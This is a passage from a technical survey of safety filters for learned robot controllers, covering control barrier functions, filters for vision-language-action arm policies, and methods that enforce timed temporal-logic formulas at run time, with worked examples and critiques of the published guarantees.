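From 500 such trajectories, the LSTM learned to predict the reference control, and the filter corrected its predictions during operation.

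The network is trained on the unfiltered control because the network does not receive the positions of the circles. After the same history, the filter might steer left in one run and right in another. A network trained to minimise the squared error on the filtered controls would tend towards their average, which could be straight ahead. It would also learn to make detours when there was nothing to avoid. The unfiltered control does not depend on the circles, so the engineer can change the obstacles without retraining the network.

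The recorded states, however, do come from filtered runs, so the network learns how to continue after a detour without learning to make one.

Liu and colleagues also adjusted the filter so that the robot would go around obstacles instead of stopping in front of them. They gave a squared change in turning rate 0.03 times the weight of a squared change in speed. Changing the turning rate by 0.5 radians per step is therefore penalized about as much as changing the speed by 0.087, where the top speed is 1.

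In tests on 1,000 random starts with new random circles, the controller satisfied the formula and avoided every obstacle in 99.5% of runs. The network took 0.4 milliseconds to compute a control, compared with 635 milliseconds for the solver. A complete run took 58 milliseconds, of which the network accounted for about 8, so the filter probably took most of the rest. In a second task, the robot had to keep returning to two regions within three steps while staying inside a circle, and it succeeded in every run.

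The filter keeps the robot out of the circles but does not ensure that it meets the formula's deadlines. A detour could make the robot reach region A at step 11, one step too late. Liu and colleagues do not say why the five runs failed.

### What the guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues write that the filter guarantees safety however badly the network performs. This is nearly right for their first task, because the simulated motion matches the filter's model exactly and the circles do not move. The robot can also stop within one step, which leaves the margin unchanged, so the filter problem always has a solution. But the filter checks only the sampled positions, and the robot can travel one unit per step, so it could cut through a small circle between two safe samples.

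The same barrier would not work for Leung and Pavone's car, because the car cannot stop at once. At 5 m/s, even the hardest braking carries it another 2.1 m in the next half second. If a wide obstacle is 1 m ahead, no permitted control can meet the constraint. A better barrier for driving straight at an obstacle at distance d is

b = d − v²/6,

which subtracts the stopping distance at a deceleration of 3 m/s². At 5 m/s, it reaches zero 4.2 m before the obstacle. Full braking keeps b constant, so the filter always has at least one solution. The distance to an obstacle is thus a safety requirement, but it is a control barrier function only if every safe state has a permitted control that meets the condition.

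The model must also be accurate. In the wall example, the margin can shrink to 0.027 in three steps. Liu and colleagues applied pushes of up to 0.05 in each direction when generating data for their second task, and a push of 0.05 at that margin would carry the robot through the wall. An engineer can require a margin larger than the largest possible push, but not for Leung and Pavone's car, because its Gaussian disturbance is unbounded.

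A safety guarantee requires more conditions when the controller is a robot arm policy guided by cameras. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) lists a fixed hazard, exact knowledge of the robot's state and all shapes, a safe start, and a filtering problem that stays solvable in continuous time. Agarwal's system does not meet these conditions, so Agarwal presents the system's reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

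Systems also differ in what they do when the filter finds no safe action. Agarwal's system runs the policy's original action, which is the riskiest choice. The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) makes the constraint soft, so the robot can violate it but incurs a penalty. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) switches to a separate policy trained for safety. An emergency stop is simpler, but it only helps if the robot can stop in time and nothing is moving towards it.

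### How a filter can make a policy fail

A filter's correction can take the robot away from the demonstrated paths, just as a policy's own small errors can. If the policy then chooses a poor action, the filter may have to correct that too, which moves the robot further away.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. Their diffusion policies learned three simulated tasks from 200 demonstrations each, and the tests added a ball moving across the table. On average, the policies completed 70% of runs without a filter and 4% with one based on a control barrier function. On a real robot that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space, the success rate was 77% without a filter and 43% with one. However, every unfiltered run violated the safety constraint at some point.

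Their alternative changes the robot's speed but not its path. At each step, the program checks whether the robot could still stop safely, given everywhere that people and objects could have moved by then. If not, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. This raised the success rate on the sorting task to 80%, with no violations. The method requires known limits on the measurement error and on how fast people and objects can move.

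Braking produces few unfamiliar inputs here because the policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds. Leung and Pavone's network receives the speed, and its memory takes in a new state every half second, so a long pause could itself be unfamiliar. The pause would also use up time that the formula allows for the task. If an obstacle stays on the intended path, braking alone cannot complete the task.

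### Demonstrations that allow for the filter

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the control barrier function and changes the demonstrations instead. In its method, InteR-VLA, people demonstrate several ways to complete each task, so the policy is more likely to be able to continue the task after a correction.

They support this with a short proof. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_new the distribution in the additional ones, and p_S the distribution when the robot runs with the filter. The distance D between two distributions is their total absolute difference, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they do not overlap. If a share β of the training data comes from the additional demonstrations, then

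D(mixture, p_S) ≤ (1 − β) · D(p₀, p_S) + β · D(p_new, p_S).

If the additional demonstrations are closer to the filtered runs than the ordinary ones are, including any share of them brings the training data closer to those runs. For example, if the ordinary demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6, the additional ones are at 0.8, and the additional ones make up three quarters of the mixture (β = 0.75), the mixture's distance is at most 1.0.

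The proof does not show how much the success rate will improve. Nobody can check its condition before running the robot with the filter. The proof also treats p_S as fixed, although a retrained policy will visit different states. The case for the method therefore depends on the robot trials.

Each policy in the main trials learned from 50 direct demonstrations per task and 150 more of one kind:

- Normal: the demonstrator takes the direct path, with obstacles in view but not in the way.
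- Diverse: there is no obstacle, but the demonstrator takes a curved path or shifts it to the left or right.
- Multi: an obstacle blocks the direct path, and the demonstrator passes above it, to its left or to its right.

A Franka robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path in every trial. Huang and colleagues used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

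| Task and model | Normal, no filter | Normal, with filter | Diverse, with filter | Multi, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter prevented collisions in all 240 filtered trials. With normal demonstrations, however, it also reduced π0.5's completion rate from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task. The unfiltered rates include runs with collisions. The improvement from 5% to 65% or more is far too large to be due to chance. The differences between Diverse and Multi are too small to tell from 20 trials which is better.

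Both kinds of varied demonstration also helped with obstacles of new sizes, types and positions, beating normal demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points in every setting. Variety mattered more than quantity. On the sponge task with π0.5, adding just 50 demonstrations gave a safe success rate of 60% with Multi and 50% with Diverse. The benefit carried over between tasks. A policy trained on 100 Multi demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 normal ones of the drawer task closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% for normal demonstrations alone.

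The varied demonstrations could not replace the filter. Without it, π0.5 collided with familiar obstacles on the sponge task in 20% of trials after Diverse training and 35% after Multi training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates rose to 50% and 65%. Every trial had an obstacle in the way, so the results do not show whether varied demonstrations make the robot perform worse when the path is clear.

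The result helps explain the high success rate in Liu and colleagues' experiment, since their training data also included detours. Anyone recording eight or 32 drives should likewise vary the route deliberately. With partial supervision, a program could also run the filter inside the simulated drives, so that the formula scores the filtered trajectory. Leung and Pavone did not try this.

Some reinforcement learning methods train the policy with its safety filter active. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the policy trains with the filter it will have in operation and learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. The policy in *FAITH* (2026) also trains through its filter, with no safety term in its reward. That filter is learned and only approximates the ideal one, so the paper's safety lemma does not cover the deployed controller.

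Other methods change imitation learning directly. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between steps that improve task performance and blocks of steps that move the network's actions towards their corrected versions. This is the opposite of training on the unfiltered control, and it makes sense if the constraints will be the same in operation, whereas Liu and colleagues expected them to change. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) steers the expert towards dangerous states during recording, so that the data include the expert's actions there. The filter in *TAIL-Safe* (2026) guides the robot back towards states where, according to the training data, the policy can succeed.

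### What filters for vision-language-action models take as known

In simulation, a filter can read obstacles' positions directly, but on a robot running a vision-language-action model, it must use sensors to identify what to avoid. AEGIS, a 2025 filter that several later systems extend, has a vision-language model name one hazard at the start of each task. It then uses depth images to fit an ellipsoid around the hazard, and keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, away from the first. This relies on the strong assumptions that the hazard stays still and that only the gripper can hit it, so AEGIS offers no protection if the hazard moves or the forearm hits it.

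Five systems from 2026 make different assumptions. Agarwal extends AEGIS to moving hazards and more of the arm. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues) uses the attention weights the policy gives to different parts of an image to determine which object the policy is about to approach. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues) builds the barrier from a map of occupied space. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues) adds a route around the obstacle. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai) lets the user state the constraint in words.

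| System | What it takes as known | Part of the robot it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | one hazard, which may slide but not turn or change height | gripper, wrist and forearm |
| Park, Zhang and colleagues | the shape of every movable object, and that the policy attends to its target | gripper |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | a map that never understates the occupied space, and joints that follow commanded speeds | whole arm and any object it holds |
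| Park, Hong and colleagues | an ellipsoid around the obstacle, and the policy's next few actions | gripper |
| Tabbara and colleagues | a constraint in words, of a type used in training | whole arm and any object it holds, in the collision tasks |

Agarwal's filter reduced collisions from 66% to 27% of simulated episodes across six patterns of hazard motion, and raised safe success from 29% to 50%. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Better perception would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In one test, the collision rate was 46% without a filter, 22% with the filter, and 18% when the filter knew the hazard's exact shape and motion. Some of the rest may happen because the filter doesn't protect the elbow and upper arm, or because its corrections arrive too late. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named the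 wrong object, so the filter guarded against hitting that object instead.

Park, Zhang and colleagues treat everything except the policy's target as an obstacle, so they don't have to choose a hazard. When obstacles moved, collisions occurred on average in 71% of episodes with a filter that fixed obstacle positions at the start, and in 27% with their filter. With stationary obstacles, the fixed filter was often as good or better. They call their barrier a practical margin rather than a certificate. It measures the gap between two ellipsoids along a chosen direction. A positive gap proves that the ellipsoids are apart at that moment, but the filter predicts the next gap with a linear approximation, and the ellipsoids may not fit the real objects.

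Wilkinson and colleagues' filter has the strongest guarantee of the five, provided its assumptions hold. It checks points spaced closely over the robot's surface and enlarges the obstacles by that spacing, so the surface between the points is safe too. The barrier is zero at the obstacles' surfaces and positive in free space. In simulation, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%. Picking up an object breaks one of the usual conditions, because the object starts in contact with the table. The filter must then bring the object into the safe set before keeping it there.

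Park, Hong and colleagues address the problem of the robot stopping in front of the wall. If the policy's planned path is blocked, their method compares a route to the left with one to the right and adds a term to the filter's objective that steers the robot along the better one, while the safety constraint still applies. The safe success rate rose from 47.2% with AEGIS to 49.7%, a difference of eight episodes in 320, which could easily be chance.

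The filter of Tabbara and colleagues needs no obstacle map during operation. A learned network estimates from images whether an action will lead to violating an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". When the robot had to move a block past such objects, the filter reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. They state that the filter provides no guarantees. Its training relied on exact distances from the simulator because the best vision-language model they tested recognised only 56.4% of the violations it was shown.

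## Enforcing a whole temporal formula at run time

The safety filters described so far only keep a robot out of unsafe states, so they would let it stand still in a safe state until its deadline had passed. To enforce a formula such as "reach region A within ten steps and never touch the obstacle", a filter also has to track what the robot has already done and how much time is left, and check whether the rest of the task is still possible.

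### When a history can still be completed

For a system without disturbances, z_{t+1} = f(z_t, u_t), *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) calls a history z₀, …, z_t feasible if some sequence of future controls makes the whole trajectory satisfy the formula, and violated otherwise. A history can be violated before anything visibly goes wrong. For example, a robot that moves at most 1 m per step has already failed if it is 6 m from its goal with five steps left.

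To enforce the formula, a filter should permit an action only if the history is still feasible afterwards. If the robot starts from a feasible state and the formula has a finite horizon, this is enough:

1. A feasible history has at least one continuation that satisfies the formula. The first control of that continuation leads to another feasible history, so the filter always has an action to permit.
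2. Every permitted action therefore leads to a history from which the robot can go on.
3. At the horizon, nothing in the future can affect the formula any more, so a feasible history is one that satisfies it.

The rule is also as lenient as possible, because every action it blocks would have made a violation certain.

The permitted actions depend on the history as well as the state. Of the two robots at x = 2, the filter must allow one to move only right and the other only left. The filter therefore needs a memory, as the controller does. Han and colleagues record, for each predicate and each time step at which it matters, whether it held, failed or is still undecided. They prove that if two histories have the same record, exactly the same futures complete them successfully.

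Before operation, their program works backwards from the horizon. For each time step and each record, it computes the set of states from which success is still possible. A state belongs to the set if some control leads from it into the next step's set. During operation, the program only has to update the record and check whether the current state is in the set for that time step and record.

In one of their examples, a room that leaves the range of 20 to 25 °C must return to it within five minutes. At full heating, their model takes the room from x degrees to 0.86x + 4.4 in one minute. A cold room must therefore be at least 18.1 °C with one minute left, 16.0 °C with two, and 13.5 °C with three. Below these temperatures, the room cannot reach 20 °C in time, so a violation is inevitable even though the deadline has not yet passed.

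The program by Han and colleagues raises alarms but does not change the controls. A filter could use the same sets by permitting any control that takes the system into the next set. The method covers nested operators, including "eventually always". Its weakness is the computation required beforehand, which Han and colleagues describe as still challenging for highly nonlinear systems with long horizons. The number of possible records can also double with every time step at which a predicate matters.

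A robot subject to disturbances needs a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever disturbances occur, not just one continuation that satisfies it. No such strategy exists when the disturbances are unbounded, like the pushes on Leung and Pavone's car.

### A value function as the filter

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a number, the value V of a history, which is the highest robustness that any future can still achieve. Q(history, u) is the highest robustness still achievable after the robot takes action u. The filter lets the proposed action pass if its Q is zero or more, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. The paper counts a robustness of exactly zero as satisfaction. The motion model is again deterministic.

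Always choosing the action with the highest Q may fail to complete the task. In a small counterexample, a system has two states, 0 and 1, and each action selects the next state. The task is to reach state 1 eventually, with no deadline.

1. From either state, the system can reach state 1 in one step.
2. After any action, including the choice of state 0, success is therefore still possible, and every action has the same Q of 1.
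3. A policy that maximises Q may break the tie by choosing state 0.
4. The same tie occurs at the next step, so the policy can choose state 0 forever. The value is 1 at every step, and the system never reaches state 1.

To fix this for a policy, So and colleagues find the fewest steps in which it can achieve the best score, then count down from that number, choosing actions that achieve the score in time. From state 0, this takes one step, so the policy has to move to state 1 immediately. If the robot must keep returning to several targets, the policy visits them in a fixed order and then starts again.

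They prove that these policies are optimal for a fragment of temporal logic. In the list, p, q and r stand for conditions on a single state, and φ and ψ for any formulas in the fragment:

- p, "always p", and "next φ", which means that φ holds from the next step
- "p until φ", "p and φ", and "φ or ψ"
- "always ((p₁ until r₁) and (p₂ until r₂) and …)"

"Eventually φ" is "p until φ" with p always true. Adding a timer to the state allows formulas with deadlines. Many formulas that join two temporal formulas with "and" can be rewritten to fit the fragment, but it has no general rule for them. For example, it does not cover "always (p or eventually (q and eventually r))".

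The filter has two guarantees. Under the weaker one, if the robot can still satisfy the formula now, it can still do so after any filtered action. The robot might still never satisfy it, because a nominal policy (the controller whose actions the filter checks) could postpone the task forever, as in the two-state example. Under the stronger guarantee, the robot satisfies the formula, provided that keeping the value from ever becoming negative implies success. According to So and colleagues, this condition holds if every "until" and "eventually" has a finite deadline.

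As printed, the condition uses the value of the present state alone, which would restart the time count at every step. A robot one step from its goal would then always count as able to reach it within five steps, however long it had already waited. The filter itself uses the value of the whole history, which makes the guarantee correct, because a history that is still feasible when the last deadline passes has already met it.

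In a simulated test, two agents on a grid had to reach a worksite within 60 steps, collect their gear before entering, fetch a key before opening doors, and keep moving between a wood store and a saw. They also had to avoid walls and stay exactly two cells apart. The nominal policy sent one agent to get coffee or tea instead. The pair still carried out the specification with the full filter. When the filter enforced only the safety rules, the agents stayed safe but blocked each other and did not finish the task.

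The drone test used one small Crazyflie drone, a similar but shorter formula, and a nominal policy that only tried to reach the worksite. Without a filter, or with a filter for safety alone, the drone crashed or got stuck. Only the flight with the full filter satisfied the specification. So and colleagues report individual flights but no success rates. Their stronger guarantee also does not cover this formula, which requires the drone to visit the wood store and the saw repeatedly but sets no deadline for each visit. The filter could therefore let a nominal policy hover at the worksite indefinitely. Requiring a visit to the saw at least once every 50 steps, for example, would close this gap.

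Enforcing the formula this way requires knowing Q. A program can compute Q exactly on a small grid, but a table with 100 values for each of the car's four state variables would have 100 million entries, before counting time steps and progress through the task. The table would also be valid for only one layout of the scene. In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) split the value function of a formula into a graph of simpler ones and learn those with reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting policies on a team of drones and a four-legged robot. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) also uses decomposition to compute the value function of a timed formula.

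A learned Q is an estimate. If it is 0.2 too high, the filter can approve an action after which the best achievable robustness is −0.2, so the task can no longer be satisfied. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which inaccurate value functions make a controller switch between subtasks at the wrong moment. That paper also extends the decomposition to a disturbance that acts as an opponent, but so far only for two types of task: reaching two targets, and reaching one target while always avoiding a region.

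### Comparing time left with time needed

For a robot that can move freely in any direction, nobody has to compute a value function over histories. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use a control barrier function measured in seconds:

b = time left − (distance to target + target's top speed × time left) / (robot's top speed − largest disturbance).

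The fraction is the time the robot needs in the worst case, so b is the time it can spare. Suppose the robot has 15 s left and 10 m to go, and its speed is 1 m/s after subtracting the largest disturbance. If the target stands still, b is 15 − 10 = 5 s. If the target can move at up to 0.3 m/s, it could get 4.5 m further away, and b falls to 15 − 14.5 = 0.5 s. This is slightly pessimistic because the formula assumes the target moves away for the full 15 s, while a robot that sets off at once closes the gap at 0.7 m/s or more and arrives within 14.3 s.

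Most tasks have several targets. A program searches for an order of visits that meets every deadline in the worst case. It then computes a margin for each visit, accounting for the travel time of all earlier visits. If the robot in the example also has to reach a second fixed target, 8 m beyond the first, within 20 s, the margin for that visit is 20 − 10 − 8 = 2 s. The filter enforces the smallest margin, so the robot can spare 2 s rather than 5 s. When the formula allows a choice, such as either of two charging stations, the program picks the one with the larger margin.

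At each moment, the filter searches for the smallest correction to the proposed velocity that keeps the margin b from shrinking faster than γb, where γ is a constant. For a fixed target and a net speed of 1 m/s, the robot must approach at a speed of at least 1 − γb. With γ = 0.1 and a margin of 5 s, this minimum is 0.5 m/s. With γ = 1, the filter makes no correction until the margin falls to 1 s.

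If the speed limit makes the constraint impossible to meet, the filter relaxes it by the smallest possible slack ε. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the margin then never falls below −ε/γ, so the robot is late by at most ε/γ. This bound depends on how much slack the robot needs, which nobody knows in advance.

The proof also leaves out the disturbance, which appears in the margin but not in the constraint on how fast the margin may shrink. Suppose the top speed is 1.2 m/s, a steady push of 0.2 m/s carries the robot away from the target, and the nominal policy commands zero velocity. With γ = 0.1, the margin starts at 5 s and follows −2 + 7e^{−0.1t}. The filter never needs slack, so according to the theorem the robot should arrive on time, but after 15 s it is still 0.44 m short. Subtracting the worst-case push in the constraint would fix this, and the robot could always meet the stricter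 constraint by driving at full speed.

The filter was active throughout reinforcement learning, so it enforced the formula even when the policy was untrained. The agent's own goal was to reach a region and stay there. Each episode lasted 300 steps and started from a state in which the task was possible.

| Task | Satisfied during training |
|---|---|
| Visit either of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps | 99.56% |
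| Stay ten steps at one moving target within the first 60 steps and ten at another between steps 150 and 180, and visit a moving charger in every window of 110 steps | 95.2% |

Most violations were late arrivals. These results are good given that the robot did not know the targets' future paths. However, the simulated disturbance was random and would partly cancel over time, unlike the steady push in the example. The agents earned less reward than an unconstrained agent because they had to keep leaving the region where they earned it.

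The main limitation is the motion model, a single integrator, in which the robot sets its velocity directly and can immediately move in any direction. A car has to turn and accelerate first, so dividing distance by speed underestimates the time it needs. Yüksel and colleagues suggest adding the time for turning but do not fully analyze such vehicles. The calculation also uses straight-line distance. If an obstacle forced the robot in the example into a 6 m detour, its margin would be −1 s instead of 5 s.

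### Barrier constraints inside the network

*Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2023) makes the filter the last layer of the network to avoid a mismatch between training and filtered operation. The earlier layers propose a reference control. The last layer, called BarrierNet, solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest control that meets a set of barrier constraints. The solution is differentiable, so the robustness gradient passes back through BarrierNet to the earlier layers.

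Each constraint comes from one predicate in the formula. Suppose the robot has to enter a circle with a radius of 1 m within ten seconds and starts 6 m from its centre. The predicate's margin is h = 1 − distance, which is −5 at the start. The barrier adds a term that decreases with time:

b = h + 5.5 − 0.55t.

At the start, b is 0.5, so the constraint is met. Keeping b at zero or above requires the robot to be within 6.5 m of the centre at first, 3.75 m after five seconds and 1 m after ten, when the permitted circle coincides with the target. For "always[a,b]", a similar term decays to just below zero by the time the interval begins. For an obstacle, the barrier is the predicate's own margin. The program deletes each constraint once the robot has fulfilled it or its interval has ended.

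Training adjusts how each circle shrinks and the multipliers that set how fast each barrier may approach zero, which an engineer would otherwise have to choose by hand. The circles must also be compatible. If the robot must reach one region by 2 s and another by 5 s, the permitted circle for the later region must still overlap the earlier one at 2 s. Liu, Xiao and Belta impose this condition on every pair of regions. This may not be enough for three or more regions, because three circles can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

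In the test, a robot controlled by its acceleration had to reach one region within 2 s and another between 2 and 5 s while avoiding two obstacles. With BarrierNet, the average robustness was positive from the start of training. The same network without the final layer needed about 150 iterations to reach a positive average and ended with a lower score. Barriers with random, untrained settings also satisfied the formula, but by a small margin.

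Liu, Xiao and Belta state that any network with this last layer satisfies the formula from every permitted starting state. This holds only if the optimisation problem always has a solution. Their test had no limit on acceleration, which made a solution much easier to find. With a limit, one constraint might require hard acceleration towards a target while another required hard braking before an obstacle.

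The follow-up, *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, addresses this problem in two ways. It lets the multipliers change during the run, so the network can relax a constraint while its barrier is far from zero and tighten it later. It also adds feasibility to the training score. For the robot controlled by its acceleration, each barrier has an intermediate quantity that combines the barrier's current value and rate of change. As long as this quantity is positive, a large enough multiplier makes the constraint feasible. Training therefore uses a longer formula, which requires the robot to carry out the task, keep its controls within their limits, and keep every such quantity positive until the corresponding constraint is deleted.

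The test used the same task with each acceleration component limited to between −10 and 10. The score in the table covers both the task and these limits.

| Version | Highest average robustness in 500 iterations |
|---|---|
| Multipliers fixed during each run | about 0.45 |
| Multipliers that change during the run | about 0.6 |
| The same, with feasibility in the training score | about 0.7 |

The version with changing multipliers sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits during training when the feasibility terms were left out. With them, the average score stayed positive throughout training. In ten sampled runs per method, several with fixed multipliers cut through an obstacle, while all ten with changing multipliers satisfied the formula.

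The improvement is clear, but the network still has to learn feasibility, and the method does not guarantee it. In this test, the acceleration limits were also part of the training score rather than hard constraints in the last layer. The program solves the optimisation problem only every 0.1 s, so the robot can break a constraint between solutions. A large multiplier makes this more likely because it lets the robot approach the boundary faster. The model includes no disturbance.

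Both versions exclude "until", "or" between conditions, and nested temporal operators. They could enforce the car's obstacle constraint, but could enforce "eventually always[0,8]" only if an engineer fixed in advance when the four slow seconds should begin.

### One robot about to miss a deadline

To compare these methods with online adaptation, take the same robot with 15 s left, 10 m to go and a top speed of 1 m/s. There are no disturbances or obstacles. Its learned policy approaches the goal at 0.6 m/s, so it would need 16.7 s and arrive late.

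- Online adaptation simulates the rest of the run, finds that the robot will be 1 m short, and starts to change the network at once.
- A static safety filter never acts, because the robot is in no danger. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), for example, the filter looks one step ahead and switches to a backup policy if the robot would leave a set that a program has proved safe.
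- The value-function filter permits the slow approach for 12.5 s. The robot then has 2.5 m to go and 2.5 s left, and the filter makes it drive at full speed until it arrives exactly on time.
- The sequential barrier with γ = 0.1 starts to act after 2.5 s, when the margin has fallen to 4 s. It raises the speed gradually, and the robot arrives about 1.3 s early.
- A BarrierNet constraint acts according to its learned schedule. If the permitted distance shrinks steadily from 10.5 m to zero, the constraint starts to correct the speed within five seconds.

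| Method | What it must know | What it guarantees | Formulas covered | Computation at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online adaptation | motion model, distribution of disturbances, positions of regions and obstacles | nothing | any STL formula with differentiable predicates | simulates the rest of the run; about 100 ms for the car |
| Static safety filter with a certificate | motion model, verified certificate, backup policy | the robot stays in the certified set | "always avoid" | a few network evaluations |
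| Value-function filter | exact motion model, Q for every history | the formula holds, if it has finite deadlines and Q is exact | the fragment listed earlier | compares the Q of possible actions, after heavy computation beforehand |
| Sequential barriers | positions and velocities of targets, top speeds, largest disturbance | punctual visits, if there is no disturbance and no need for slack | timed visits and stays, joined by "and" or "or", with at most two nested operators | one small optimisation problem |
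| BarrierNet | exact motion model | the formula holds, if every optimisation problem has a solution and nothing goes wrong between samples | "eventually" and "always" with time limits, joined by "and" | network evaluation and one small optimisation problem |

A filter that acts early leaves room for error but takes control from the learned policy sooner. The value-function filter interferes least, but it uses up all the spare time before it acts, so a push of 10 cm away from the goal in the last 2.5 s would make the robot late. Requiring Q to be at least some positive value, instead of zero, would make the filter act earlier. This helps only if the predicates measure something useful, since Q for "reach the goal by the deadline" is a distance, not the number of seconds left.

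Adaptation is the only method in the table that can handle the car's whole formula, random disturbances and changing scenes together, but unlike the others, it offers no guarantee. It can fail even in this simple case if the permitted gradient steps do not raise the speed enough. The enforcement methods are reliable where their assumptions hold, but no method here guarantees that a car with realistic disturbances will satisfy a nested, timed formula.

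### A demonstration-trained policy under each filter

A controller trained from eight or 32 drives can serve as the nominal policy in all these designs, though its place in each design differs. The value-function filter, the sequential barriers and BarrierNet were not tested with such a controller, so how well the combinations would work is unknown.

Under the value-function filter, the trained network outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, and the filter compares their Q with zero. The network needs no changes, and the car drives in the demonstrated style as long as the task remains possible. After that, the filter may apply full speed or hard braking, which the demonstrations may never have included. The car's coverage task fits the fragment if an engineer rewrites it as two steps, each of which would need a deadline: the car avoids the obstacle until it begins its four slow seconds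 in the first region, and then avoids it until it is in the second region to stay.

With sequential barriers, the trained policy's output replaces the reinforcement learning agent's velocity. This suits a robot that accepts velocity commands in any direction, but not one that is steered like a car. For a car-like robot, the barrier would need a cautious estimate of the travel time that includes turning, braking and detours.

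In BarrierNet, the trained network would supply the reference control. An engineer could keep Leung and Pavone's imitation term in the loss and train the whole controller with the last layer in place. The network would learn from the demonstrations which side of an obstacle to pass, and the barriers would enforce the deadlines. Because the network trains on the corrected trajectories, it would also learn how to act in the states that the corrections lead to.

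Online adaptation can run alongside an external filter. The value-function guarantee holds for any sequence of proposed actions, so it still holds if the network's parameters change during the run. Adaptation could correct a slow approach early, while there is still plenty of spare time, and the filter would act only if the gradient steps failed. The simulated rollouts should then include the filter, because otherwise the program would try to repair predicted violations that the filter would prevent.
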